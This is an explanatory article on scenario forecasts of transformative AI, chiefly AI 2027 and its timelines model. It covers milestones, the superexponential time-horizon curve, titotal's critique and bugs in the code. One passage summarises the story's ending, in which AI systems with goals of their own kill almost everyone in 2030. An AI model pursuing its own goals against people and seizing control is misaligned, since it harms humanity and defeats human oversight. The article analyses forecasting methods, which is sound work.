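# Scenario forecasting of transformative AI: whether complex models can be checked

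## What these forecasts are and what it means to check them

A scenario forecast of transformative AI is a dated, step-by-step account of how artificial intelligence might come to match and then exceed human abilities, and what would follow. Its authors offer it as at least a serious possibility. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some forecasters add a numerical model, a set of equations that a computer runs thousands of times to produce a range of dates. Such a model is semi-formal because its equations and code are explicit and some of its inputs are measured, but its structure and many other inputs rest on judgement.

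The best-documented example is *AI 2027*, a story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027, with several research supplements. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small research group, and its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. When the group published the story in April 2025, nearly everything in it was still in the future, so readers could not compare it with the outcome. The practical question is which parts of such a forecast anyone can check in the meantime.

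Forecasters divide the subject into timelines, meaning when AI reaches a capability milestone, and takeoff, meaning how fast capabilities grow after that. One takeoff question is whether it would take months or decades to get from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that is far better than people at everything.

Much of the recent work also depends on a measurement called the time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives AI agents a set of mostly software tasks and estimates how long skilled people need for the same tasks. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability. In METR's early data, it was about a fifth as long. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the AI 2027 supplement on timelines, started from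 an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, AI Futures Project's plain-language introduction to the measure, argues that a straight line on METR's graph is a good starting point for a forecast.

### From milestone to story

A forecaster first has to choose what to forecast, and the choice can move the date by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the similar-sounding milestone of full automation of labour.

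AI 2027 addresses this problem by using narrower milestones. Its timelines model forecasts when a company will have a superhuman coder. A company reaches this milestone when 5% of its computing budget can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Later work by the same group uses a less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder, which can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff.

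A milestone also needs conditions. *Timelines Forecast* assumes no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption. Later forecasts were less clear about their conditions. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about whether its dates allowed for government intervention, and that some of its authors had assumed they did not. Its dates now apply to a world in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is clearer, but if a government or company slows AI development, a late arrival will no longer clearly count against the forecast.

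Next come the equations that link inputs to progress. The August 2026 update contains a model small enough to work by hand. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies: at an uplift of 2, they finish in one week what would otherwise take two. The model assumes that uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, doubles at a constant interval. If *u* is today's uplift, *U* the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and *d* the doubling time in months, then:

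months until Automated Coder = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates are *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = 5. They give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which means spring 2028.

Anyone can check that arithmetic, but the inputs are harder to check. Kokotajlo's evidence for today's uplift included a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2 and a survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic, whose answers averaged 4. METR thought its own result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The formula gives a wait of about 33 months with an uplift of 1.2 and about 13 months with 4. Raising the target uplift from 20 to 32, the median value in the group's full model, adds less than four months. For the doubling time, the Anthropic surveys implied about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly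 in deference to colleagues who thought the true figure was longer.

Larger models add feedback. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduces the group's main model, in which computing power and research labour drive AI progress, and more capable AI then speeds up the research. The model first tracks the automation of coding, then the automation of "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments, and finally the period in which AI improves itself without human researchers. This feedback is the reason for building something more elaborate than the hand calculation, but it also means an error in one part of the model can affect all the others.

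The modeller then sets the parameters. *Timelines Forecast* used both measurement and judgement for this. It took the current time horizon from METR's data. For the horizon's doubling time, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had several measured trends, including 7 months over 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months from 2024 onward and 2.5 months on a different programming benchmark, and they chose 4.5 months. They could not get the horizon a superhuman coder needs from any dataset, so each relied on his own judgement. Lifland's median was ten years of human work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. These medians differed by a factor of 80, yet the model gave both men a median forecast of 2027, which suggests that the result depended heavily on the growth curve.

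The same supplement contains a second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimates when AI will master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for whatever the benchmark leaves out. One gap is the ability to work without automatic feedback. Lifland's estimate of this gap is a guess, though he showed his working, which is more than most forecasters do. He asked the language model o3-mini to multiply three rough ranges, got roughly 0.8 to 45 months, and kept that range because it seemed about right. The model uses a lognormal distribution, which puts the median at the geometric mean of the two bounds, so his central estimate was 6 months. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated 18.3 months for the same gap.

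Once every input has a range, the computer runs a Monte Carlo simulation, in which it repeatedly draws a random value for each input and calculates a date. Lifland used 5,000 runs to measure the effect of each change he made to the model in May 2025, and warned that differences of a month or two might be noise. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 samples from an earlier model by Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. More runs reduce the noise but don't correct a poor guess about an input. The modeller must also decide which inputs move together. Lifland and Jurkovic drew the sizes of their gaps with a positive correlation, reasoning that if one of these abilities proves hard for AI, the others probably will too.

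Most of these forecasters adjust their simulation's output for what the model leaves out and call the result their all-things-considered forecast. In April 2025 Lifland's two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his reasons: the model might rest on confused thinking or a poor framework, it might lack important factors, and other methods gave later dates. With the new model of December 2025 he again moved the median for full coding automation later, from late 2030 to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In January 2026 he put AGI about a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model ignores the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. Someone who audits only the code will therefore miss adjustments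 that can shift the forecast by years.

The first draft of the AI 2027 story predates its timelines and takeoff forecasts. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he wrote that draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The forecast of computing power came early and went more or less straight into the story. By the time the timelines and takeoff forecasts came, moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. Those forecasts influenced the spacing of some milestones, but they mostly served to explain the authors' reasoning. The authors wrote the story one period at a time, reached an ending, threw it away and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A flaw in the timelines model therefore weakens the published case for 2027, but it doesn't show where the authors' belief in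 that year came from.

### Why model at all

The AI Futures Project concedes that only some of its model's parameters have a basis in data and that nobody should trust the model completely. It defends using a model mainly on grounds of transparency. Without one, its forecasters would still weigh the same trends and arguments, but "implicitly and all in our head". With a model, others can see how they weigh them and change the values they disagree with. The forecasters also find that a model helps them work out which arguments matter most. Their best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

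The argument from transparency seems right only as far as the assumptions really are visible, and the group's own history offers a test. Between April and December 2025, the group moved its median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, and it attributes more of that change to better modelling than to new evidence about AI. A critic can fairly take this as proof that the earlier dates depended on how the group happened to set up the equations, and a defender can fairly reply that without equations nobody would have found the problem.

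The AI Futures Project's models belong to a series of forecasting models that began with estimates of computing power. Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train something comparable to the human brain, and when AI developers could afford it. Later models added the effect of AI on AI research, and the most recent ones use measured performance on tasks instead of a comparison with the brain. "Effective compute" in the table is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

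| Model | What drives the date | Headline date | Main inputs set by judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, biological anchors (2020) | Growth of effective compute up to a requirement based on the brain | Transformative AI: median 2050 | The brain-based requirement; future algorithmic progress |
| Davidson, Full Takeoff Model (2023) | A similar requirement, plus AI that gradually automates research | AGI: 2040 with Davidson's settings | The requirement; the gap in effective compute between automating 20% and 100% of tasks |
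| AI 2027 timelines model (April 2025) | The time-horizon trend, or a benchmark plus gaps | Superhuman coder: medians of 2027 and 2028 (Lifland) | The horizon needed; the size of most gaps; future speed-up from AI |
| Epoch AI, GATE (2025) | A brain-based requirement, plus automated research | AGI: 2034 with median parameters | The requirement; the automation gap |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | The time-horizon trend, plus automated coding and research taste | Automated Coder: median late 2030 (Lifland) | The horizon needed; how far the trend bends upward |

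The dates for Cotra, Davidson and GATE come from the AI Futures Project's review of its predecessors and are historical rather than current forecasts. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The rows are not directly comparable, because they use different milestones and different statistics. The GATE figure is the model's output when every input is set to its median, which can be far from the median of a full set of simulations.

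### What AI 2027 claimed

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as it uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its AI research uplift is 1.5, meaning a week of work on algorithms with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in March 2027 and, in August, an AI that outdoes people at all AI research tasks. In November it develops an AI vastly better than the best human researcher, and in December artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, and AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and keeps control.

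The authors described the scenario as "one of many possible futures" and said their guesses became much less certain after 2026. Lifland told AXRP that they had aimed for the most likely course on the large questions and filled in details they knew were improbable. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals that the AI has in the story.

The year in the title of AI 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is later when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps model of April 2025, the modal year for a superhuman coder was 2027, the median was December 2028, and the 80% interval ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050. At publication, Kokotajlo's all-things-considered median for AGI was 2028, up from 2027 when the project began, and Lifland's was 2031.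 The pace of events within the story, however, was roughly the authors' median guess, and they thought events could plausibly go about five times slower or faster.

Newspapers confused these figures when the group published its new model. The AI Futures Project complained in January 2026 that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others had compared the old modal year with the new model's output under median parameters and reported the difference as a change of mind. The forecasters had moved to later dates, but by less than that comparison implied. Kokotajlo then moved his Automated Coder median earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Anyone scoring AI 2027 must first decide whether to score the story, a model's output,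 or a named author's all-things-considered forecast.

### Verification, validation and calibration

Verification means checking whether the code and arithmetic do what the author intended. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, Lifland and Jurkovic meant AI research uplift to rise along a particular curve between the present and the superhuman coder. If uplift starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the halfway value should be 1.87. The code left out a subtraction and produced 3.06, which changed the model's median by about nine months. An outsider can find this kind of error with just the code and a clear statement of what it should do, without having an opinion about the future of AI.

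Validation means checking whether the model describes the world well enough for its purpose. Even if the code correctly calculates when AI will reach a ten-year time horizon, the forecast fails if a system with that horizon on METR's tasks cannot replace programmers at a real company. The AI Futures Project now considers this a serious weakness of its original approach, and doubts whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. In August 2026 it added two other ways to forecast the same milestone, based on coding uplift and company revenue, and found that all three gave similar dates. It calls this somewhat encouraging, but the agreement is modest evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also share the rest of the model. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results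 of the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the events given an 80% chance happen. (Modellers also use "calibration" for fitting a model's inputs to data, which is a different exercise.) Checking calibration takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known. In July 2022, Lifland noted that he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated AI progress on MATH and MMLU, tests of mathematical problem-solving and general knowledge, and he brought his AGI median forward to about 2050. Two misses are little evidence about a forecaster's calibration, but a few hundred resolved questions would be good evidence. The arrival of the first superhuman coder would be a single event, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among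 the main gaps in the field. Forecasters do have records on other questions. Lifland, for example, ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative when AI 2027 came out, but it is unclear how far this skill carries over to a technology that nobody has yet built.

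## The growth curve behind the AI 2027 forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic used very different thresholds for a superhuman coder, but the time-horizon model gave them the same median year. This is largely because of one formula, in a program of roughly 300 lines, that sets how fast the horizon grows. In nearly half of the simulated futures, the horizon grows so fast that the choice of threshold hardly matters.

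The model allows three kinds of growth in the horizon. Each doubling takes the same time in exponential growth, less time than the one before in superexponential growth, and more in subexponential growth. Lifland and Jurkovic put the chance of superexponential growth at 45% and 40% respectively, with most of the rest on exponential growth. These probabilities exclude the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which the model adds afterwards to all three curves. In every superexponential run, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On their median estimate, the first doubling after March 2025 would take 4.5 months, the second about 4 and the third about 3.6.

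### An infinite horizon in 45 months

Call the first doubling time *T*, and let *a* be the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings then take *T*, *T*(1 − *a*), *T*(1 − *a*)² and so on. This is a geometric series, and its sum is:

time for *n* doublings = *T* × [1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ] / *a*

As *n* rises, (1 − *a*)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches *T*/*a* and never passes it. With *T* = 4.5 months and *a* = 0.1, the limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon or on the horizon that a superhuman coder needs.

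The table compares this curve with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. It uses a work-year of 2,000 hours and excludes any AI research uplift.

| Start | Target | Doublings | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours (Jurkovic's median threshold) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours (Lifland's) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
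| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Moving from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's adds 28 months to the forecast if every doubling takes the same time, but fewer than 8 if each doubling takes less time than the last. With these shrinking doubling times, Lifland's 80% interval for the threshold, which runs from one month of work to 1,200 years, produces only a 13-month range, from 28 to 41 months. The model included his uncertainty about the threshold, but the shrinking doubling times removed most of its effect on the forecast date.

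The last row of the table comes from an experiment by a Reddit user, mambo-12345, who reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. That is 60 billion times lower than the real figure, yet it delays the result on the superexponential curve by only about eight months. In the full simulation, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The two dates differ because the simulation mixes curves. The superexponential runs barely moved, so the peak stayed where it was. But they make up less than half of the total, so the median falls among the fastest exponential runs, which needed 36 extra doublings at a constant pace.

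The value of *a*, however, matters a great deal. Going from 15 minutes to ten work-years takes 51 months if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, 37 months at 10% and 28 months at 15%. Lifland and Jurkovic gave no range for *a*, but they gave *T* a range of 2.5 to 9 months, which puts the limit between 25 and 90 months.

### Eleven data points and six stories

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model. Much of it concerns this curve, though titotal also found other faults, including places where the text and the code disagreed. Titotal argued that *a* was one of the most influential numbers in the model and objected that it was fixed at 10% without explanation. Lifland had already prepared a revision that replaced the fixed value with a range, and it appeared on the AI 2027 website that month.

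Titotal also pointed out what happens when the formula runs past its limit. Solved for the horizon at time *t*, it becomes:

horizon = starting horizon × (1 − *at*/*T*)^[ln 2 / ln(1 − *a*)]

After 45 months the first bracket is negative and the exponent is not a whole number, so the formula gives a complex number for 2030. This is less damaging than it looks, because the simulation stops when the horizon reaches the threshold, which always happens before the 45-month limit. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger thezvi called nonsense output an acceptable failure for a model that has reached a singularity.

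Titotal's more serious objection was that the data could not support the choice of curve. To show this, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. The first was the formula above, and the best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a doubling time of about 4.6 months and an *a* of 8.4%. The second, which titotal named "quadexp", has an exponent that is quadratic in time, so growth keeps speeding up but the horizon never becomes infinite. Both curves have three parameters and fit the data about equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives one of a few months.

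The first curve's fitted values are close to those Lifland and Jurkovic had picked by judgement. So the historical data don't show that their curve was wrong, at least before the model adds AI research uplift, which bends it further upward. The data don't show that it was right either, because the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 15 minutes and the two curves separate clearly only at much longer horizons. METR had fitted only an exponential, which titotal thought was the sensible choice with so few points.

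Titotal then drew six curves, each with a story about why it was the right one to extend.

| Story about the trend | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter, and the earliest data points don't count | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI research uplift and Jurkovic's median inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
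| Growth is exponential at the faster pace of 2024–2025 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth follows the quadexp curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Growth is exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

Titotal endorsed none of these stories and did not think them equally likely. Titotal estimated that their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never, depending on which data points one trusts and which curve one draws through them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025), in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog.

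The six stories give good reason to doubt any one date, but less reason to doubt that superhuman coders will arrive soon, because five of the six curves reach both thresholds by 2035. Titotal explained that most of the stories share assumptions, such as that current trends continue and that METR's time horizon is a reasonable measure of progress. Titotal did not accept all of these assumptions.

### The case for faster doublings

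Since the data cannot show which curve is right, the case for this one has to rest on other arguments. The original forecast gave several, including the shorter doubling time in METR's latest data. Titotal replied that a recent speed-up might be a blip or a move to a new, faster exponential, and that it was weak evidence for this particular formula.

Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that companies once held finished models back for longer, and that accounting for this would make the trend look more superexponential. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its main training run ended, while Grok 3 took one month. Titotal pointed out that the adjustment has the opposite effect. If the older models were finished well before their release, the same progress took longer than the time between releases, so the true trend is slower. Lifland agreed and withdrew the argument.

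Lifland and Jurkovic's remaining reason was that they thought going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks is a smaller increase in difficulty for people than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. Under the 10% rule, the later doubling should take about 60% as long as the earlier one. Titotal doubted that the later step is smaller for people, and doubted it more for language models. An amateur can do a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job needs experience. Language models learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

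In their full reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that their thinking on the subject had been underdeveloped. They also did not rely much on the recent speed-up. But after working through the theory again, they thought their 45% probability of superexponential growth had been too low, and they gave two main arguments for this.

The first argument starts from the definition of the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long people take to do them. If AI eventually becomes better than people at coding tasks of every length, it will succeed at least 80% of the time however long the task, so its 80% horizon will have no upper limit. An exponential is never infinite at a finite time, so if AI gets there after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. METR makes the same argument in its paper on time horizons.

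The step from "better than people" to "at least 80%" is a weak point, because METR grades an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person, and people also succeed less often as tasks get longer. Lifland and Jurkovic raised this problem themselves in April 2025 and left it open. In the later reply, Lifland and Kokotajlo describe three possibilities for an AI with better long-range skills than people. Its success rate might rise with task length, because a longer task also gives it more time and computing power. The rate might fall but level off above 80%. Or it might drop below 80% at some enormous length, which would make the horizon finite after all. They consider the last the least likely but do not rule it out.

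To support this, Lifland imagines human coders working at 100 times normal speed. In the time an ordinary coder gets for one attempt, they could make 100. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The calculation assumes the attempts are independent and that the coders can tell when one has worked. Both assumptions look optimistic for a project that takes years, where the same misunderstanding could spoil every attempt.

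The second argument explains why doublings might come quickly once tasks are long. Getting from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, which helps little in other subjects, while getting from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, breaking work into parts, and noticing and correcting mistakes. Those skills apply to almost any long project and to each of its parts, so an AI that improves at them should improve at many kinds of long task at once. thezvi similarly argues that a person who can work reliably for a year has solved most of what makes ten years hard, apart from ageing and changes in their life. A system that can recover from its errors would avoid most of the problem of small errors adding up over a longer project.

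### Titotal's rejoinder

Titotal had answered a shorter version of these arguments in June 2025, pointing out that with the model's median inputs, the horizon would go from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. The formula above gives the same result. A company would release an AI that succeeds on 80% of thousand-year tasks but only about 40% of ten-thousand-year tasks, and five weeks later its next model would succeed on 80% of the longer ones.

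Titotal asked what could cause such a jump. A company's computing power, training data and staff hardly change in five weeks, and the forecast accounts separately for AI's contribution to research. A person who takes on an enormous project can study, find a mentor and learn on the job. Titotal argued that the equivalent for an AI is new training, which produces a new AI model and takes much longer than a few weeks. Titotal suspected that the forecast counted one effect twice, once in the growth curve and again in AI's contribution to research.

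The model's thresholds are far below thousand-year tasks, but the same problem appears within the range the forecast uses. On the median curve, the horizon goes from five work-years to ten in under four weeks. Shared planning skills might explain such a jump if one round of training could improve them all together. This is still a hypothesis, and neither side has measurements of how hard successive doublings are at those lengths.

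Thezvi's defence of the curve gives some support to the suspicion of double counting. Thezvi thought that superexponential growth should not begin until AI can handle tasks of several minutes, because before then a person has to stay involved and AI saves little time. This is a reason to expect AI to speed up research, which the model already covers with its uplift, but it doesn't explain why long tasks should be easier to master than short ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own arguments separate the two effects, so double counting is a risk in how people justify the curve and not necessarily an error in the model.

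### Where the curve starts to bend

If AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, the first argument shows that the curve must bend upward somewhere, but not where. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though they think such an abrupt change unlikely. Kokotajlo adds that even someone who expects a sudden jump should be unsure of its date, and so should give it a probability that rises fairly smoothly over time. This is a fair reason to allow for early dates, but it gives little support to a rule that makes each doubling 10% shorter than the last, starting from a 15-minute horizon.

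The horizon at which doublings start to get shorter makes a large difference. If each doubling takes 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one month of work, and each one after that is 10% shorter than the last, reaching ten work-years takes about five and a half years, compared with just over three when the shortening starts at 15 minutes. Most of the original curve's time savings therefore came from tasks shorter than a month, where the argument from planning skills is weakest. Lifland expects strong superexponential growth to begin somewhere between weeks and months.

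His own intuitions also give the original curve some support. He estimated how much easier some doublings are than others before working out what his answers would imply for the formula. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. He concluded that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones. But applying 7% up to one month of work and 30% after that gives about 39 months to reach ten work-years, almost the same as the original 37. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether doublings already get somewhat easier between minutes and weeks, which measurements can settle sooner than any other question in this dispute.

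Lifland and Kokotajlo also have an answer to the nanosecond experiment. They tie the doubling time to how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Their answer is mathematically sound, although Thezvi took the experiment as proof that something in the model was wrong. Following the 10% rule backwards from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds gives a doubling time of about 16 years. The horizon then takes about 160 years to return to 15 minutes, which is no longer absurdly fast. However, the program did not make this adjustment, and the answer does not address the more practical problem that a forecast made from today's horizon still depends mainly on *T* and *a*.

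### Whether the curve changed the forecast

In an exchange on titotal's blog, Kokotajlo said that people hated the superexponential curve even though it didn't change the final forecast much. He thought he could have avoided the criticism by using a faster exponential, like the third of titotal's six stories, and explaining in words why he expected progress to be faster than METR's trend.

The original model's results partly support him. The AI Futures Project later calculated that, with every input at its median and AI research uplift included, a superhuman coder would arrive in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. This 20-month difference matters little to anyone asking whether to prepare for such AI within the decade, but it matters a lot for a scenario set in 2027, because only the superexponential curve puts the coder in that year.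 Lifland said in June 2025 that anyone very confident that doublings do not get easier should think a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 significantly less likely, but still more than 10% likely given the model's other assumptions.

Lifland's revised model of May 2025 had already changed the growth curve. It assigned about a 90% chance to growth becoming superexponential eventually, but only a 25% chance to it being superexponential from the start. In the cases where the change came later, growth stayed exponential until the horizon reached a randomly drawn length. Titotal saw no justification for the delay. Lifland explained that the argument for doublings getting easier is much stronger at long horizons, though he was not sure that a delayed start was the right way to represent this. The delay does at least match his reasoning better than superexponential growth from the start.

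The AI Futures Model of December 2025 returned to a curve that is superexponential from the start. In this model, the horizon depends on effective compute rather than directly on calendar time, and a "doubling difficulty growth factor", *d*, replaces 1 − *a*. Growth is exponential when *d* is 1 and superexponential when it is lower. Lifland and Kokotajlo say they tried other formulas but found no equally simple one that better fitted Lifland's intuitions. They set the median of *d* at 0.92. They rejected 0.7, the value implied by Lifland's comparison of weeks with years, because it fitted the past poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

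The choice of growth curve affects the new model's dates more than it affected the old model's. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve with an exponential one and kept his other inputs, his date for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. He got 2030 when the exponential curve used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months. But he doubted that the other inputs should stay the same, because an exponential trend would change what a given horizon means and therefore which horizon an Automated Coder needs.

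Thomas Kwa, a researcher who later built a simpler model from similar parts, found that changing *d* could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He considers the time horizon too poorly defined to determine *d* precisely. In a test that left the model's other settings at their defaults, even a very slight curve, with *d* at 0.99, put the Automated Coder in January 2040.

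The greater sensitivity probably has two causes. Lifland's median threshold rose from 10 work-years to about 125, which adds between three and four doublings, and these take much longer if each doubling isn't easier than the last. In the new model, AI also speeds up research less before it can automate coding, so the speedup offsets less of the delay from a slow growth curve.

Kwa believes that evidence about uplift already counts against dates as late as 2049. He argues that if AI sped up coding very little before 2025 and noticeably by early 2026, automation must be rising steeply. He calculates that full automation of coding would then come before about 2045, even if the horizon grows only exponentially. Lifland replied that there was too little evidence about current uplift, or its trend, to say much.

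The AI Futures Project's August 2026 calculation from coding uplift doesn't require *d* or a threshold in work-years, but it uses a constant doubling time, which is also an assumption about the shape of a growth curve.

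## Bugs, unnoticed assumptions and text that does not match the code

Lifland and Kokotajlo still defend the superexponential growth curve but accept that other parts of the AI 2027 timelines model were wrong. They fixed the bugs and weaknesses that the critics titotal and Peter Johnson had pointed out, and made a few small corrections of their own. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, these changes moved the time-horizon model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's inputs. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

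The model had bugs and mismatches between its code and its write-up. Anyone who reads both can find the mismatches. The model also relied on an assumption that its authors never noticed, which is harder to find because they could not list it for reviewers to question.

### The uplift formula, run backwards

The time-horizon model measures progress in "2024 months", each equal to a month of AI progress at the 2024 pace. It first calculates how many of these months separate today's AI from a superhuman coder, then simulates progress one day at a time. If AI speeds up research, each day adds more than a day's worth of progress, so the superhuman coder arrives sooner. AI's help with software does not produce more computing power, so the program averages the software speed-up with a fixed value of 1 for computing power.

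Titotal ran this simulation backwards by giving it negative time steps. The formula treats 2025 like any other year, so it should also give sensible values for earlier years. The simulation starts at a pace of 1.1, where 1 is the reference pace of 2024, and for 2022 it gave about 0.6. Titotal calculated that this would make AI progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. In the appendix to the forecast, Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

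Titotal suspected that the authors had set the starting value to 1.1 and assumed this would make the model match Jurkovic's guess. But the speed-up since 2022 depends on the ratio of the 2025 value to the 2022 value. The formula gives 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if a superhuman coder speeds up research by a factor of just 1.17. Titotal concluded that the formula was bad.

Lifland and Kokotajlo later traced the problem to the missing subtraction in the code. Lifland had meant the part of uplift above 1 to grow by a constant factor, but the program applied a constant factor to the whole of it. If *x* is the fraction of the distance to a superhuman coder that AI has covered, the two versions are:

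intended uplift = 1 + 0.1 × 75ˣ

coded uplift = 1.1 × 7.73ˣ

| Position | Coded uplift | Intended uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start, by half the distance | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Start of the simulation | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| A quarter of the way | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| Halfway | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Three quarters of the way | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two versions agree at both ends, where a forecaster sets the values by hand and is most likely to check them. In between, the coded uplift is too high, which explains the nine-month error. Before the start, it falls below 1, which makes no sense for a number that compares research with AI to research without it.

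An outsider could see the strange result but could not tell whether it was a mistake or deliberate. The write-up contained almost no equations, and *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes that the write-up was not precise enough to show what Lifland intended. The best evidence of his intention is that the code stored the uplift inputs with 1 already subtracted. Lifland took responsibility for the bug and said it was simple enough that he should have caught it. The authors say they would have found it if they had run the model backwards before publication.

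Their first reply to titotal, in June 2025, shows how such a bug can remain even after someone points to its effects. They wrote that they had not had a chance to look deeply into this part of the critique, and that the speed-up from AI research seemed intuitively reasonable. It probably did seem reasonable, since an uplift of 3 halfway to a superhuman coder is not obviously absurd.

The bug also made one comparison with history look better than it should have. The exponential version of the model assumed faster doublings than METR's long-run trend, so it should have missed METR's earliest data points when run backwards. But the bug slowed the model's past progress so much that the curve passed fairly close to them. With the bug fixed, the fit to the three earliest points is clearly worse. A reviewer who checked only the original curve might have been reassured about the model.

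The authors tested the corrected formula against six people's estimates of how much earlier AI models had sped up research. The six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, Jurkovic and three trainee researchers working with the AI Futures Project. The authors collected the estimates before looking at the formula's own values, and the two roughly agreed. This agreement removes the contradiction that titotal found, but it is weak evidence for the formula because nobody measured the speed-up at the time.

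A smaller inconsistency remained after the fix. The starting uplift of 1.1 is relative to research without any AI, but a "2024 month" already includes the help AI gave in 2024. The authors estimate that this help sped up research by a factor of 1.03 to 1.08, so the starting pace relative to 2024 should have been only about 1.02 to 1.07.

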